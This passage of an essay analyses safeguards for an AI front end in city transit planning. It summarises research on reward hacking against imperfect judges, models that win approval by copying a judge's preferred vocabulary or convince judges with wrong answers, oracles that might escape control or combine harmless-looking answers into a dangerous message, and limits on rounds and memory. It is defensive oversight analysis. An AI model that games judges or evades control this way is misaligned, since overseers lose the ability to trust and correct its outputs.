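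With GPT-4 in both roles, the gap was smaller, and the human scores rose in the later rounds. This does not by itself show that better models solve the problem. *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* cites earlier reinforcement-learning work in which more capable agents exploited faulty rewards more effectively, and true performance dropped sharply above a certain level of ability. The reward in those experiments stayed the same as the agents improved, whereas the judge in the essay experiment improved along with the writer. A city that upgrades its front end but keeps the same planners is closer to the reinforcement-learning case.

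*From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) tested selection without revision, the nearest equivalent to a front end that sends many queries and keeps one answer. A small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, wrote up to 512 answers to each problem, and a reward model, trained to predict how people would rate an answer, picked one. The paper also tested a picker that ignored the rating and preferred typical answers, meaning those whose internal representation in the reward model a small network could predict well. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

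| Problems | Reward model, best result at any number of answers | Reward model, 512 answers | Most typical answer, 512 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 79.3 | 71.5 | 80.3 |
| Harder mathematics (MATH-500) | 11.5 | 8.5 | 11.9 |
| Mixed reasoning (BigBench-Hard) | 17.3 | 1.7 | 22.1 |

Choosing one of 512 answers applies 9 bits of selection. On the reasoning problems, that was enough to turn a weak system into one that was almost always wrong. Yu and colleagues explain that the reward model is accurate on ordinary answers, but a larger pool contains more strange answers that it scores too highly. A front end that compares hundreds of networks by predicted approval could fail in the same way. Preferring typical networks would reduce this risk, but it would also defeat part of the purpose of using a solver, because the best network may be one that no planner would have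 drawn.

The decline is not certain in every case. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) argues that a rise followed by a fall in quality is unavoidable for a broad class of selection methods. However, *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) points out that with an imperfect score, quality can also improve throughout or fall from the start. The damage comes from errors that favour some networks over others. If the front end overestimated the planners' approval of every network by exactly ten points, the ranking would be correct and more selection would do no damage.

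Wahi also reports on a working system in which software repeatedly revised the instructions for a language model that looked for defects in code. One revision raised the share of the model's explanations that passed an automated judge from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the model was no more precise at identifying defects and had only adopted the judge's preferred vocabulary. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a similar change, in which every explanation began with a fixed passage full of terms the judge favoured. The paper's judge matched human labels on 80% of the 15 cases used to tune it but on only 51.9% of the full set of 54, which is a warning for anyone who builds a simulated planner.

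Training against a judge can widen the gap further than revising text within a conversation. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) trained Qwen3 models on school mathematics, using a model's verdict as the reward, without access to the correct answers. The judge's pass rate rose from 72% to 94%, while the share of correct answers stayed at 20%. The wrong answers also convinced judges from other model families, and a panel of three families that all had to agree still accepted 55% of them. The low accuracy is partly due to the design, because Zhou kept the models from reasoning at length. Still, the result shows that a fresh judge may not help once a writer has learned, over many rounds, what convinces judges in general.

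A few rounds can produce most of a loop's effect. *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a loop used to build 105 test scenarios in which an agent's stored memories would distort its use of tools. A language model scored the distortion from 1 to 5. The average was 1.86 before any revision and 3.37 after one, with smaller gains from later revisions. If a transit loop behaved similarly, a limit of five rounds would prevent little of the effect, and only a limit of one would make a large difference.

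### Limiting what an answer can convey

A city could limit the content of the answers as well as their number. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) proposed this for an oracle, an AI that can affect the world only by answering questions. The paper assumes, as a worst case, that the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent and wants to escape human control, and that at least one message it could send would persuade somebody to release it. Its low-bandwidth oracle can only choose from a list of answers people have already judged safe. In the extreme case, it answers yes or no. If people cannot vet each answer, they can estimate the length of the shortest dangerous message and permit only shorter ones.

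The oracle must also optimize only the reward for its next answer. Otherwise it might give a series of answers that are harmless one at a time but dangerous together. Armstrong and O'Rourke illustrate the problem with a question that has 1,024 possible answers (10 bits), when people trust only messages of up to 5 bits. People could ask one oracle for the first half of the answer and another for the second. This is safe if they can check the first half and reward the oracle before asking for the rest. If they can judge only the complete answer, the two oracles could each supply half of a dangerous message. Even if every answer on a list is safe by itself, a pair of them may not be.

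In the transit case, the danger comes from what the front end can tell the planners. The solver has no goals, so limiting its answers restricts only what the front end can learn. In a low-bandwidth version of the loop, the city's engineers might draw up and check 32 networks, and the front end would name one of them, conveying 5 bits. It could still name the network that would please the planners most, but the planners would be choosing among designs that engineers had found acceptable.

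Limiting the answer to one of 32 networks makes the system much less useful, because it wastes the solver's ability to search a trillion networks and engineers must design the 32 themselves. The front end also could not explain its choice, because even a short paragraph conveys far more than 5 bits. Barring explanations would have some value, given that the AI persuaders in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues wrote nearly 300 words per message. But planners who cannot ask why a line avoids the hospital will find it hard to notice that the front end misunderstood them.

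Armstrong and O'Rourke recommend the design for questions that divide into small parts, each of which people can check before moving to the next. For some transit decisions, the front end could propose one line at a time, and an engineer could check each line's cost and journey times before seeing another. The city would get a somewhat worse network, because the best one may contain lines that look poor on their own.

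They also warn against questions with self-fulfilling answers, like the startup forecast in Heitzig's example. A short list of answers limits how many outcomes the oracle can bring about this way, but it does not give the oracle a better basis for choosing among them.

### Memory across sessions

A limit of five rounds per session does little to restrict the search if the next session begins where the last one ended. In the search for the highest acceptable weight on amenities, five rounds in March and five more in April narrow the range to 1/1,024 of its original width, as ten rounds in one sitting would. If a vendor pools results from 200 cities that each use their five rounds, its product has data from 1,000 rounds on what planning offices accept.

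The memory is most obviously in a stored transcript, but it can also be in notes the front end keeps about the client, in standing instructions that the vendor revises based on earlier conversations, or in the next version of the model, if the vendor trains it on the transcripts. Wahi's comparison of these methods shows that a system can adapt without any change to its weights. A single choice among answers can exploit a judge's weakness once, but an instruction that exploits it affects every later conversation until somebody removes it.

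Written instructions and notes have an advantage over weights, since people can read them, compare versions and restore an old one. But reading them won't catch every problem, because a short, innocent-looking instruction can change behaviour a great deal. For example, "Lead with the map, since this office responds well to visuals" is both ordinary advice about presentation and a prediction about what will win approval.

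The strictest remedy is to keep no memory. Bengio and colleagues specify this for Scientist AI. Each query goes to a fresh instance, so identical queries get the same result. They note that anyone could turn the system into an agent by feeding its outputs and new observations into its next query. They also consider whether a hidden agent could reconstruct its situation from details in the question, and one of their safeguards is to leave any reference to the AI out of the query. In the transit case, a planner who pastes last month's network and the committee's comments into a new request restores most of the memory that the city deleted.

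Deleting everything also has a drawback, because the planners would have to explain the hospital's late shift again every month. As a compromise, the city could keep the planners' requirements and discard their reactions. It could maintain a list of requirements that the planners could read and edit, for example that the last bus must leave after 11 p.m. and that no line may cross the cemetery. The front end would not record which maps they praised or which objections they dropped when it pressed them. Some entries would be hard to classify, but a person could decide those. The city could also count rounds per decision instead of per session, so that a network that takes six months to agree on has a single allowance of rounds.

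### The case for more rounds

All these limits restrict the planners as well as the front end. A request in ordinary language is ambiguous, and people need further rounds to discover that the system misunderstood them. In the courier example, the user got the strict priority on delivery delay only after several requests, and ParetoChat's results on the larger test problems improved when the simulated user kept asking.

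Suppose the front end misreads 30% of messages, including corrections, and the planners notice 80% of the misreadings. After a single round, 30% of the final networks answer the wrong question. If the planners can object once, the share falls to about 13%, which consists of misreadings they missed and corrections the front end misread. With two objections it is about 9%, and with no limit it is about 8%. Most of the benefit comes from the first two corrections, and more rounds can't remove errors that the planners never notice.

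The rounds in this calculation all begin with a message from the planners. If the front end sends forty queries between two of their messages, it learns nothing new about what they want, so it is not correcting a misunderstanding. The city could therefore limit the two kinds of round separately, allowing the planners as many corrections as they like and the front end one query per message, with an extra query only when the solver reports that no network satisfies the constraints. The log would include each extra query and its reason.

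This rule does not stop the front end from learning, through the corrections, which flaws the planners look for. An engineer who has taken no part in the conversation could check the final network, since the front end has had no chance to learn what that engineer overlooks. The planners could also give their corrected requirements to a fresh copy of the front end in a single request. If the new loop returns much the same network in one round, the requirements probably determined the original result. A very different network would give the planners reason to ask what else in the long conversation influenced the original one.
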